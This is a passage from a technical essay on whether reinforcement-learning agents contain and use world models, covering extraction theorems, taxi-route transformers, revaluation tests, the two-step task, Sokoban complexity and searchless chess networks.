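| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |

The agent switches at $r = 7$, and the algorithm returns $(7 - \tfrac12)/10 = 0.65$. The proof of the general error bound uses $7/10$ instead. Ten tries can't show which estimate is better, because an optimal agent switches at 7 for any probability between about 0.645 and 0.741. The result is even less precise for a less competent agent, which could switch at either 7 or 8 if its failure rate is 0.4.

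Ten tries correspond to a goal of depth 21, since each try adds two steps (reaching cell 2 and moving right, then the outcome) and the first step adds one more. The procedure uses only the agent's first step, so the agent never has to carry out the tries. Repeating the procedure for every transition gives a complete model of the environment.

Rare transitions are the hardest to recover. If a transition happened only 6% of the time, ten tries would all fail in 54% of cases, so an optimal agent would always choose "at most $r$", just as it would if the transition never happened. Agents with limited depth therefore don't need accurate knowledge of unlikely transitions.

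### Why one goal is not enough

The theorem is consistent with the earlier example of two different corridors that share the same optimal values, and hence the same optimal policy, because that example has only one fixed reward. An agent's choices then reveal only which action is best for that reward, whereas Richens and colleagues need its choices for a series of goals about each transition. To tell the two corridors apart, we could start the agent in cell 2 and give it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left first and later go right from cell 1 into cell 2, or it can step right first and later go right from cell 1 and arrive anywhere other than cell 2. An optimal agent would step left in the original corridor and right in the altered one.

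Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is optimal for every goal that can be achieved in one step, its policy gives no bound on any transition probability. In their proof, every action has the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. More generally, one-step goals only require the agent to know which action is more likely to succeed. It can know that moving right is better than moving left without knowing whether the chances of success are 70% and 60% or 7% and 6%. The size of the probability matters when the agent tries an action repeatedly and must choose between aiming for at most 7 successes and aiming for more than 7.

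### Random policies and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Its first result covers agents that choose at random between actions. The procedure now records how often the agent picks each alternative and looks for the value of $r$ beyond which the agent favours "at most $r$". For 1,000 tries, $p = 0.7$ and a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound rises from about 0.015 to 0.020.

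This works only if the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices contain no information about the floor.

Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that don't see the true state. It holds even in worlds where every state looks the same, because the goals in the proof do not require the agent to find its way. With no time limit, an agent that moves at random will eventually reach cell 2 and try the transition ten times. It only has to bet on the right number of successes with its first step. The goals also refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such a world would not need to know the transitions. He also suspects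 that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false.

Another of Cifuentes's results uses much simpler goals. "At most 7 successes in 10 tries" covers 968 different orders of success and failure, whereas Cifuentes offers the agent a choice between two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. If the probability of success $p$ is 0.7, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row to one failure, because $0.7^3 = 0.343$ is more than 0.3, but prefers one failure to four successes in a row, because $0.7^4 = 0.240$ is less. These two choices place $p$ between 0.682 and 0.724. The theorem therefore applies to agents with narrower abilities than the original version suggested, though they still have to weigh long sequences of events correctly.

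### Containing a model without using it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose an engineer works out the answers to the ten-try choices in the corridor and stores them in the agent as a list, with "left" for $r$ from 0 to 6 and "right" for $r$ from 7 to 10. Anyone who reads the list can infer that $p$ is about 0.7, but the agent only looks up its first step and never predicts what a move will do. It contains a model in the theorem's sense, but it doesn't plan while acting under any definition that requires using the model.

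The case would be different if the agent ran the extraction procedure on its own policy and planned with the result. On Sutton and Barto's definition, a model must be something the agent *can use*, so whether the information counts as a model depends largely on whether the agent has a way to access it.

The theorem alone can't rule out an agent that stores its responses, because the proof needs only a small set of goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and ten choices for each make 20,000 stored first steps, which is a small table. There is still a good argument that a truly general agent would use a model. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table could hold the answers to all of them. An agent that handles every goal must compute its answers, and the most compact way to do so is probably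 to use the transition probabilities. This argument depends on how many goals the agent can really handle.

### Competence in patches

The theorem's guarantee also depends on the agent's worst-case performance. An agent that excels at most goals but always fails at one has a failure rate of 1, and the bound then allows any error.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents estimated the transition probabilities from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering and planned with those estimates. Although every agent failed completely at some goals, the procedure still approximately recovered the transitions. At the greatest depth tested, its average error fell from about 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. This suggests that the method tolerates uneven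 competence. However, the agents had explicit models from the start, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already uses but doesn't test whether a model-free network acquires one.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that uneven competence is unavoidable. They prove that if an agent is not optimal and chooses its actions only from the current state and the goal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each part of a task does only about 37% as well as possible on a hundred such parts in a row. The proof excludes agents with memory, which could keep track of their progress through a long goal, so it is less general than the paper's phrase "general agents are not universal" suggests.

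Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's model one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single transition, and check whether the agent's choices match that transition's true probability. Where they match, the probability can be estimated accurately from the policy, with an error that shrinks faster with goal depth than in the original theorem. The check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so the method can be used to test what an agent knows but not to learn about an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues also proved that behaviour can be misleading outside the certified transitions. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as competent.

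They illustrated the idea in a maze with 625 states, where the agent planned with an incomplete model it had estimated from experience. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops.

Networks trained on difficult tasks probably have patchy models like this. MuZero's learned model, for instance, is accurate mainly for actions close to those the agent usually takes. The theorem gives no guarantee about DRC, because Sokoban is not communicating (the player can't undo some pushes) and the network learned to pursue only one kind of goal. Researchers found the network's partial transition model, which handles the routes of single boxes, only by examining its weights.

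### Good directions from a poor map

Navigation offers a direct test of whether good performance requires a good model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks learned to predict the next turn from the origin, the destination and the turns so far, without ever seeing the map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. This is supervised sequence learning, not reinforcement learning, but it raises the same question because the networks were not explicitly trained to build a model.

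One network learned from shortest routes. For pairs of intersections it had not trained on, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the network's turns with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% it was 6%, and at 50% it was zero. A network with an accurate map and a way to find routes on it should have recovered from most of these detours.

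A second network, trained on random walks through the city, was much more robust and still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. But two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow the same continuations, and the network treated such routes consistently only half the time. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by its routes. The result had streets pointing in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over the rest of the city. When they added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

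In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the random-walk network does contain a good map. From its activations they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also replaced the activations for the taxi's current intersection with those for another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from there. It never did so without the replacement, and did so in 8% of cases when they substituted activations for a random intersection. The network therefore uses its record of where the taxi is.

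The network also has information about which streets connect the intersections. When the researchers inserted the activations for an intersection and gave the network a move, the activations for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets. A separate set of activations encodes the direction of the destination. Removing it left the network's moves legal but severely reduced its ability to reach distant destinations.

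Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the network losing track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activation. When the taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in training, the pattern for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can take over. They also found that the test of matching continuations can fail even when the network represents the position correctly. It did so for all 146 pairs of routes they examined, yet 94 pairs failed the test, mainly because the continuations were long and unusual. Strengthening the correct position after every move raised success on a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, which supports their explanation, though most of the failures remained.

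In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's position with the same accuracy for only 12.7% of intersections. A probe found the correct next intersection for 23.5% of street moves, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk network. The shortest-route network did encode the direction of the destination. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for the shortest-route network, which gave nearly perfect directions, but seems wrong for the random-walk network, whose map they drew.

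These results don't contradict the theorem. A network that finds shortest routes but fails after a detour has a high failure rate on many goals that an agent with a good map could achieve. The network trained on random walks was exposed to many more ways of approaching each destination, which may be why it learned the streets better. The experiments show that an agent can perform impressively without meeting the theorem's condition.

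They also show that a network can contain a model of its environment without being able to use it. If the shortest-route network could give correct directions between every pair of neighbouring intersections, anyone could use its answers to list Manhattan's streets and reconstruct the map, but the network would still get lost after a wrong turn.

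## Whether changes in the world can separate planners from agents with stored responses

Random detours revealed a weakness in the taxi network that its ordinary scores had not shown. Psychologists use a similar method, called a revaluation test, with animals. They teach an animal a task, change something about the world, and check whether the animal adjusts before it can relearn by trial and error. An agent with a model can work out how the change affects actions it has not tried since, while an agent that only stores responses should carry on as before.

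### Latent learning and unwanted food

The test grew out of a dispute about what animals learn. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an action becomes more likely when a reward follows it. Edward Tolman thought animals also learn what their actions lead to. In 1930, he and Charles Honzik reported on rats that had wandered a maze for ten days without finding food. Once food appeared at the end, these rats improved abruptly and soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning. One-step Q-learning can't produce it, because its estimates stay at zero without rewards and the first reward changes only the estimate for the last move.

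*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a human version by Gläscher and colleagues, who taught people which choices led to which states and then told them what the states were worth. Only someone who used the learned transitions could choose well straight away. People chose well at first, but the influence of planning then declined quickly.

Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, point out that on Tolman's view, a rat should press a lever less if it no longer wants the food, and also if pressing no longer produces the food. Experimenters usually test the first prediction by outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenter lets the rat eat its fill of the pellets, or pairs them with illness, and then returns the rat to the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat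 can't learn from it that pressing now brings food it no longer wants. If it presses less anyway, it must have connected the lever with that particular food.

Rats do press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they often press as much as before. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this by proposing that the brain has two controllers and relies on the less uncertain one at each choice. One controller searches a tree of possible consequences, and the other reads cached values, which contain no information about the food itself.

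Search makes better use of limited experience because every new fact immediately affects all the estimates, but each step of the search adds some error. Cached values improve slowly, but looking them up adds almost no error. Search should therefore control the lever press early in training, and cached values should control it later. If a rat has two actions that bring two different foods, it gets less experience with each, so search should stay in control for longer. Rats trained this way do remain sensitive to devaluation. Simulations by Daw and colleagues reproduced both results. Evidence from brain damage also supports the idea of two systems. Damage to the prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation, while loss of dopamine input to the dorsolateral striatum keeps heavily trained rats sensitive.

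But a rat that fails the test may still have a model. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that insensitivity may come from trouble retrieving what the animal learned or turning it into action, rather than from habit.

### The corridor with a smaller reward

Suppose the corridor agent has finished learning and someone tells it, before it walks again, that the reward at the right end is now 0.2 instead of 1. An agent with a table of action values has no entry for that reward, so it still goes right from every cell. From cell 1 it gets a return of $0.729 \times 0.2 = 0.146$ when it could have had 0.5. An agent that reruns value iteration with the new reward gets values of 0.5, 0.45, 0.405 and 0.3645 for cells 1 to 4 and goes left from all of them.

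Correcting only the table entry for the last move doesn't help much. If the value of going right from cell 4 drops to 0.2, the agent steps left, because the entry for going left still holds 0.81. In cell 3, the entry for going right still holds 0.9, so the agent returns to cell 4. It goes back and forth until further learning lowers the old estimates. A Dyna agent could pass the test with stored values alone if it had time for enough simulated updates after finding out about the change. Passing therefore doesn't show when the agent did its planning.

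### Storing where actions lead

An agent can also pass part of the test without any search or simulation. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, stores how often the agent expects to enter each state in the future, with later visits counting for less:

$$M(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, \mathbf{1}[S_{t+k+1} = s'] \,\Big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\Bigr]$$

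Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the agent enters $s'$ at that step and 0 otherwise. If entering $s'$ pays $R(s')$, the action values are

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

For an agent that always goes right, the stored visits for going right from cell 1 are 1 for cell 2, 0.9 for cell 3, 0.81 for cell 4 and 0.729 for the right end. The agent can learn these numbers from experience with the same kind of one-step update that model-free methods use for values. Since the rewards are stored separately, a new reward changes every action value at once.

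The table gives the action values that each agent uses after the right end's payment falls to 0.2, with going left before going right.

| Cell | Stored action values | Successor representation | Recomputed with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.729 | 0.5 / 0.146 | 0.5 / 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.656 / 0.81 | 0.131 / 0.162 | 0.45 / 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.729 / 0.9 | 0.146 / 0.18 | 0.405 / 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.81 / 1 | 0.162 / 0.2 | 0.365 / 0.2 |

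The successor agent correctly turns left in cell 1 but still goes right in the other three cells. Its stored visits describe its old behaviour, so it values a left step from cell 2 as if it would then turn round in cell 1 and walk to the right end. If it recomputed the visits for its new behaviour, it would turn left in cell 2 as well. Two more rounds would correct cell 3 and then cell 4, in the same way that Jack's car rental program improved its policy.

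A change in the layout is harder for this agent. Suppose the right end still pays 1 but a wall now separates cells 2 and 3. A planner that knew about the wall would go left from cells 1 and 2. The successor agent would walk into the wall, because its stored visits still lead from cell 1 to the right end.

In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) used this idea to explain how animals could behave like planners with brain circuits that resemble those for model-free learning. They also proposed two extensions that remove some of the idea's weaknesses. One computes the expected visits from a learned model of single steps, and the other updates them by replaying stored experience, much as Dyna updates its values. Each extension makes the agent behave more like a full planner and do more of a planner's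 computation.

The successor representation predicts that people should adapt more easily to new rewards than to new transitions. Momennejad and colleagues tested this in 2017. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design. People first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. Say that A, B, C pays 10 and D, E, F pays 1. Next, they see only the later parts of the sequences, with one of two changes:

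- Reward revaluation: B still leads to C and E to F, but now C pays 1 and F pays 10.
- Transition revaluation: C still pays 10 and F pays 1, but now B leads to F and E leads to C.

People then choose between A and D, which they haven't seen since the first phase. D is the better choice after either the reward change or the transition change. In both cases, a planner chooses D and an agent with stored values for A and D chooses A. A successor agent chooses D after the reward change, but after the transition change it still expects A to lead to C, so it chooses A.

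According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, people had difficulty with changed transitions. A planner that always searched a correct model would find the two cases equally easy, so the result suggests that people partly rely on stored predictions of where they will end up. They didn't fail completely, however, so they may combine such predictions with some planning.

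Latent learning is also weaker evidence of planning than it first seemed, because an agent can learn a successor representation while it explores without rewards. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models latent learning in this way. Such an agent's performance depends on how it explored. If it learned its expected visits while choosing every move in the original corridor by coin toss, it would go left in cell 1, the same mistake that a search with coin-tossing rollouts makes.

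### The two-step task

Devaluation experiments typically change an outcome's value only once. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which values keep changing, so each trial is a small revaluation test. Seventeen people each did 201 trials. On each trial, they chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to state $a$ 70% of the time and to state $b$ 30% of the time, and B had the opposite odds. They then chose between two options in that state, each with its own slowly drifting chance of paying money.

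Rare transitions separate the two strategies. Suppose a person values everything at 0.5, chooses A, lands in $b$, the less likely state, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of $b$ rises to 0.75. A model-free learner that credits the win to its first choice raises A to 0.75 and tends to choose A again. A planner weights the values of the two states by the chance of reaching them, so A is worth $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$ and B is worth $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$. It switches to B because B is more likely to lead to $b$.

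| Last transition | Last outcome | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Win | Repeats its first choice | Repeats its first choice |
| Common | No win | Switches | Switches |
| Rare | Win | Repeats its first choice | Switches |
| Rare | No win | Switches | Repeats its first choice |

Researchers therefore infer planning when the effect of a win on the next first choice depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

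People showed both patterns. A win generally made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but significantly less so after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixes the two sets of values:

$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{planner}}(a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(a)$$

The median weight $w$ on the planner was 39%. With this weight, the person in the example would value A at 0.68 and B at 0.57, and would probably choose A again. If the win had followed a common transition, A's lead would have been 0.19 instead of 0.11. Activity in the striatum, which many researchers had linked to model-free learning alone, reflected a similar mixture.

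The task is still a standard measure. In 2025, *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* used it in research on brain damage, and *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* used variants of it to measure planning in five samples. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still includes the mixed model among its baselines.

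### Model-free strategies that look like planning

In the original task, planning brings almost no extra reward. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a planner and a model-free learner, each with its best settings, and both earned a reward on about 56% of trials. An agent that chose at random in the first step did about as well. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no gain from planning in its simulations. This is a particular problem with animals, which may settle for a simple routine if a complex strategy brings no extra reward.

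Akam and colleagues therefore studied a simpler version with larger differences between good and bad choices. Each first choice led to its usual state 80% of the time, and the two states gave rewards with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which swapped every 50 trials. The planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%. But in this version the model-free learner also showed the behavioral pattern used to identify planning, although it took no account of transitions.

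The false sign of planning comes from what the agent already preferred before the trial. A win after a rare transition has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ if the agent made the better first choice, but $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ if it made the worse one. Such wins are therefore relatively common after worse choices. The agent tends to make worse choices when it has no strong preference, so it is less likely to repeat them. Adding a term to the analysis for the tendency to repeat better choices removed the false sign. The effect was tiny in the original task, so Akam and colleagues don't think it undermines the earlier human studies.

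The correction doesn't help against agents that represent the task differently. Akam and colleagues simulated two of them. The "reward-as-cue" agent treats the last trial's result as a signal for what to do next. It learns four responses by model-free trial and error:

- After a win in $a$ or a loss in $b$, choose A.
- After a win in $b$ or a loss in $a$, choose B.

These responses produce the full pattern of a planner without the agent having to predict where A or B leads. However, the agent uses only the most recent trial, while a planner's values reflect many trials, so an analysis that looks several trials back can tell the two agents apart.

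Even this analysis fails to separate the "latent-state" agent from the planner. This agent treats either $a$ or $b$ as the good state at any time and keeps a probability for each possibility. If it starts at 50% and wins in $a$, the probability that $a$ is good rises to $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 80\%$. After a second win in $a$ it is about 94%, allowing for a small chance that the states have swapped. The agent usually chooses A if $a$ is more likely to be good and B otherwise. It behaved much like the planner and won about as often.

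Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they simulated 10 sessions of 10,000 trials for each agent, whereas people in the original experiment did about 200 trials each. Akam and colleagues doubt that people could learn the latent-state strategy in so few trials, especially when experimenters have explained the transitions to them. The strategy is more plausible for animals that have trained for a long time. People may also use it after long practice, because a distracting second task then disrupts their planner-like choices less than it does in beginners.

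The latent-state agent has no model in Sutton and Barto's sense, since it cannot predict where an action will take it. But it tracks a hidden state of the world, which a plain table of action values doesn't. For this reason, Akam and colleagues see model-based and model-free learning as a spectrum.

### A recurrent network trained without a model

The same ambiguity affects a well-known result with neural networks. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network with a model-free algorithm on many versions of the two-step task. Each episode had ten trials. The chances of moving from A and B to the two states never changed, but the states' reward probabilities did. In each episode, one state, chosen at random, gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs. After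 training, Wang and colleagues froze its weights, so it could adapt only through changes in its activations.

The network switched its choice after a rare transition led to a win and repeated it after a rare transition led to a loss, as a planner would. Wang and colleagues call this approach meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow learning algorithm produces a network that carries out a faster one. The slow algorithm was model-free, yet the network behaved as if it were model-based. Wang and colleagues noted that Akam and colleagues had offered other explanations for the pattern.

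Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) repeated the experiment with a new version of the task and eight separately trained networks. All eight showed the planner's pattern, including in an analysis that covered several previous trials. One network's internal prediction errors, the differences between the rewards it expected and received, closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2 = 0.89$) but barely matched those of a model-free one. Wang and colleagues state that the multi-trial pattern rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism.

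The multi-trial pattern counts against the reward-as-cue agent, which has four fixed responses. But it doesn't exclude the latent-state agent, which showed a similar pattern in the simulations of Akam and colleagues. The training also favoured a latent-state strategy, because the transition probabilities stayed the same and only the rewards varied. A network could do well by inferring which state was good and choosing the action that usually led there. In a different task from the 2018 paper, one of two targets was rewarded and the roles sometimes reversed. The activations of a network trained in the same way separated according to which target was currently good. I think a latent-state strategy is at least as likely as planning to explain the two-step results.

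Researchers have also given the task to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded from GPT-3's choices that it used a deliberate, model-based approach. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which examines a language model called Centaur, claims that an agent can't do the task without using an internal representation of the transitions to evaluate its first choices. The reward-as-cue and latent-state agents are counterexamples if doing the task means making the choices researchers associate with planning. Planner-like choices alone therefore don't show that GPT-3 or Centaur contains such a representation.

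### Designing a stronger test

An agent can pass a revaluation test with stored responses if it has learned a response for each change that the test might include. In the corridor, four numbers are enough to deal with every possible change in the two payments. If the right end pays $R$ and the left end pays $L$, the best choice is to go right whenever $R/L$ exceeds a threshold for the current cell:

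| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right if $R/L$ is above | 1.37 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

With the original rewards, the ratio is 2, so the agent goes right everywhere. When the reward at the right end is 0.2, the ratio is 0.4 and the agent goes left everywhere. An agent that learned these thresholds by trial and error with many different rewards would pass any test that changes only the rewards, without simulating any moves. It would fail if a wall were added between cells 2 and 3, because the thresholds are correct only for the old layout.

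A stronger test should therefore change the transitions as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which A and B occasionally swap the states they usually lead to. After a swap, a win in $a$ no longer implies that A is the right choice next time, so the fixed responses that work in the ordinary task fail, while a planner only has to update its transition probabilities. Because rewards and transitions change independently, researchers can also separate brain activity that predicts the next state from activity that predicts reward.

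An agent with stored responses could still succeed under this design if there are few possible situations. Two reward settings and two transition settings give only four combinations, and an agent could learn an action for each. This is even easier in the task that *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) used to train networks, where an input feature told the network which transition setting applied.

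The changes also need to be new to the agent, which is hard to guarantee when a network has trained on millions of episodes. One could train it on some combinations of rewards and transitions, test it on others, and make the set of possible combinations too large to store. The agent would have to learn of each change without trying the affected actions, so that it couldn't relearn their values first. A network that chose well under these conditions would have to combine separate pieces of information about rewards and transitions. It could still do this with a successor representation unless some changes made its old routes impossible or its old policy bad.

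Failing such a test would be less informative than passing it, because a network with a good map can still lose track of its position, as one of the taxi networks did. Researchers who can look inside a network can check for such problems by altering its representation of a single transition and seeing whether its choices change as a planner's would.

This kind of test is hard to apply to DRC. Every new Sokoban level already changes which moves are possible, and Bush and colleagues found that the network's routes adapted when walls appeared or vanished partway through a level. But the walls are part of the state the network observes, so it may have learned during training how to respond to them. The rules for pushing boxes and the rewards have never changed for DRC, and it has no input that would indicate a change in either. If someone altered a rule without warning, DRC would probably play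 badly at first, but so would a planner that was still using the old rule. A fair test would need a network trained on many variants of Sokoban, with the rules or the rewards for each target shown in the picture, and then tested on new combinations of them.

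## Whether planning requires computation at the moment of action

A revaluation test can show that an agent has taken a change into account, but it can't show when the agent did the computation. Researchers disagree about whether computation that the agent finishes before it has to act counts as planning.

Some definitions of planning, including Sutton and Barto's, count computation done during training. This computation is amortized, meaning that it is done once and its results are used in every later decision. Other definitions count only deliberation about the agent's current situation.

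Both sides agree on what happened with the robot that follows stored arrows through the corridor, and disagree only about whether to call it planning. A neural network is harder to classify because it does a good deal of computation every time it acts, and it isn't obvious whether that computation retrieves an answer or works one out.

### Whether a single pass can be deliberation

A policy network turns a position into move probabilities in one pass through its layers. During that pass, a network with 15 layers performs at least 15 operations in sequence, each using the results of the one before, so the computation is unlike reading an entry from a table. The value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues performs all its rounds of value iteration within a single pass, and value iteration is still planning when its rounds are implemented as layers.

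A single pass through a network can therefore be deliberation, if its layers compute the consequences of the currently available actions. But an ordinary feedforward network can't spend longer on a harder position, as a tree search can, because its depth fixes the number of steps in advance.

### The argument from complexity

Culberson's proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete shows how much this limit matters. The argument has four steps:

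1. Suppose that for every board size there were a network that always knew whether a level has a solution, and that the cost of running it grew only polynomially with the size of the board.
2. Running the network would then be a fast method for deciding Sokoban levels.
3. A fast procedure can translate any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory into a Sokoban level, so the network would give a fast method for all of those problems too.
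4. Most theorists believe that no such method exists. If so, there is no such network.

The argument allows a different network for each size, so strictly speaking it must assume that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, as Jonsson and Backstrom's theorem does.

A policy outputs moves, not a verdict on whether a level can be solved. We could get a verdict by following the policy to see whether it solves the level, but some solutions must be extremely long. If every solvable level had a short solution, a proposed solution could be checked quickly, and Sokoban would belong to the class NP, which theorists believe is smaller than PSPACE. A long solution can also consist of easy moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, yet a simple rule gives each one. To rule out a policy that does little computation per move,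 we need levels whose solutions are short but hard to find, like the planning problems in Jonsson and Backstrom's proof. Sokoban has such levels because walls and boxes can encode logical formulas, so the same reasoning applies to it.

So no amount of training can fit the answers for all boards into networks of modest size. This counts against the strongest claim for stored policies, that a good enough one makes further computation unnecessary. But a planner that computes at the moment of action avoids this problem only by taking more than polynomial time on the hardest boards. Under a tight time limit, it fails on them too.

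The argument does not apply to boards of one fixed size, because complexity classes describe only how the time or memory needed grows with the size of the board. In the levels used by Guez and colleagues, each of the 64 inner squares is a wall, or a floor square or target that is empty or holds a box or the player. That makes seven possibilities per square and at most $7^{64}$ pictures, or about $10^{54}$. A table with an entry for each picture would be too large to store, but it would be finite. The theorem is therefore consistent with a network of two million weights solving all of these levels or failing on many.

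In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved a related result that needs no unproven assumption about complexity classes. They treat a policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which must choose between two actions within a time limit. The limit grows with $n$, the number of bits that describe the state. If one limit grows sufficiently faster than another, there is a decision problem on which some policy with the longer limit is optimal and every policy with the shorter limit is arbitrarily worse. Limits of about $n^2$ and $n^{1.5}$ steps are far enough apart. The policies' programs must have bounded length, so a policy can't compensate for a shorter limit with a lookup table that grows with the problem.

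Their second theorem, on generalisation, shows that for some problems the best policy given little time to compute matches the optimal policy on all training tasks, yet does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many tasks with longer solutions. The proofs use specially constructed problems, so they don't show whether Sokoban or chess is such a problem.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Chess offers a practical way to measure how much look-ahead a network can absorb in training. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the position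 and the move.

To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It never generates the resulting positions, so it uses the network like a table of action values.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. People resign lost games while programs play on, the two ratings may not be comparable, and other programs may punish this program's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

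They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. The tournament's ratings are on their own scale, which doesn't match the scale for ratings from games against people.

| Program | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
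| AlphaZero | 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100% |

Memorisation can't explain the transformer's result, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But it is rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish it learned from, and by the usual rating formula would score about 9% against it. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether a larger network would close the gap. Search also raised Leela's rating by 566 points, although its network had learned from the results of earlier searches. In chess, then, trained networks store much of what search finds, but search during play still adds a lot of strength.

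The program also had help finishing won games. Many winning moves fall into the network's highest category, so it can't distinguish a checkmate in three moves from one in five. It might start towards one checkmate and then switch to another, and it sometimes failed to win as a result. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves once all of them had an estimated winning chance above 99%. An agent that stored a sequence of moves would not need this help, because it could continue with the checkmate it had begun.

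Later networks play better without search than earlier ones. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes a transformer designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that versions comparable in size to their own network play better with less computation. As an example of "long-term planning", Monroe and the Leela team show a position in which their network finds a famous king walk by the grandmaster Nigel Short. Finding the right move doesn't show whether the network worked out the walk or recognised the kind of position that calls for one.

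### Look-ahead inside Leela

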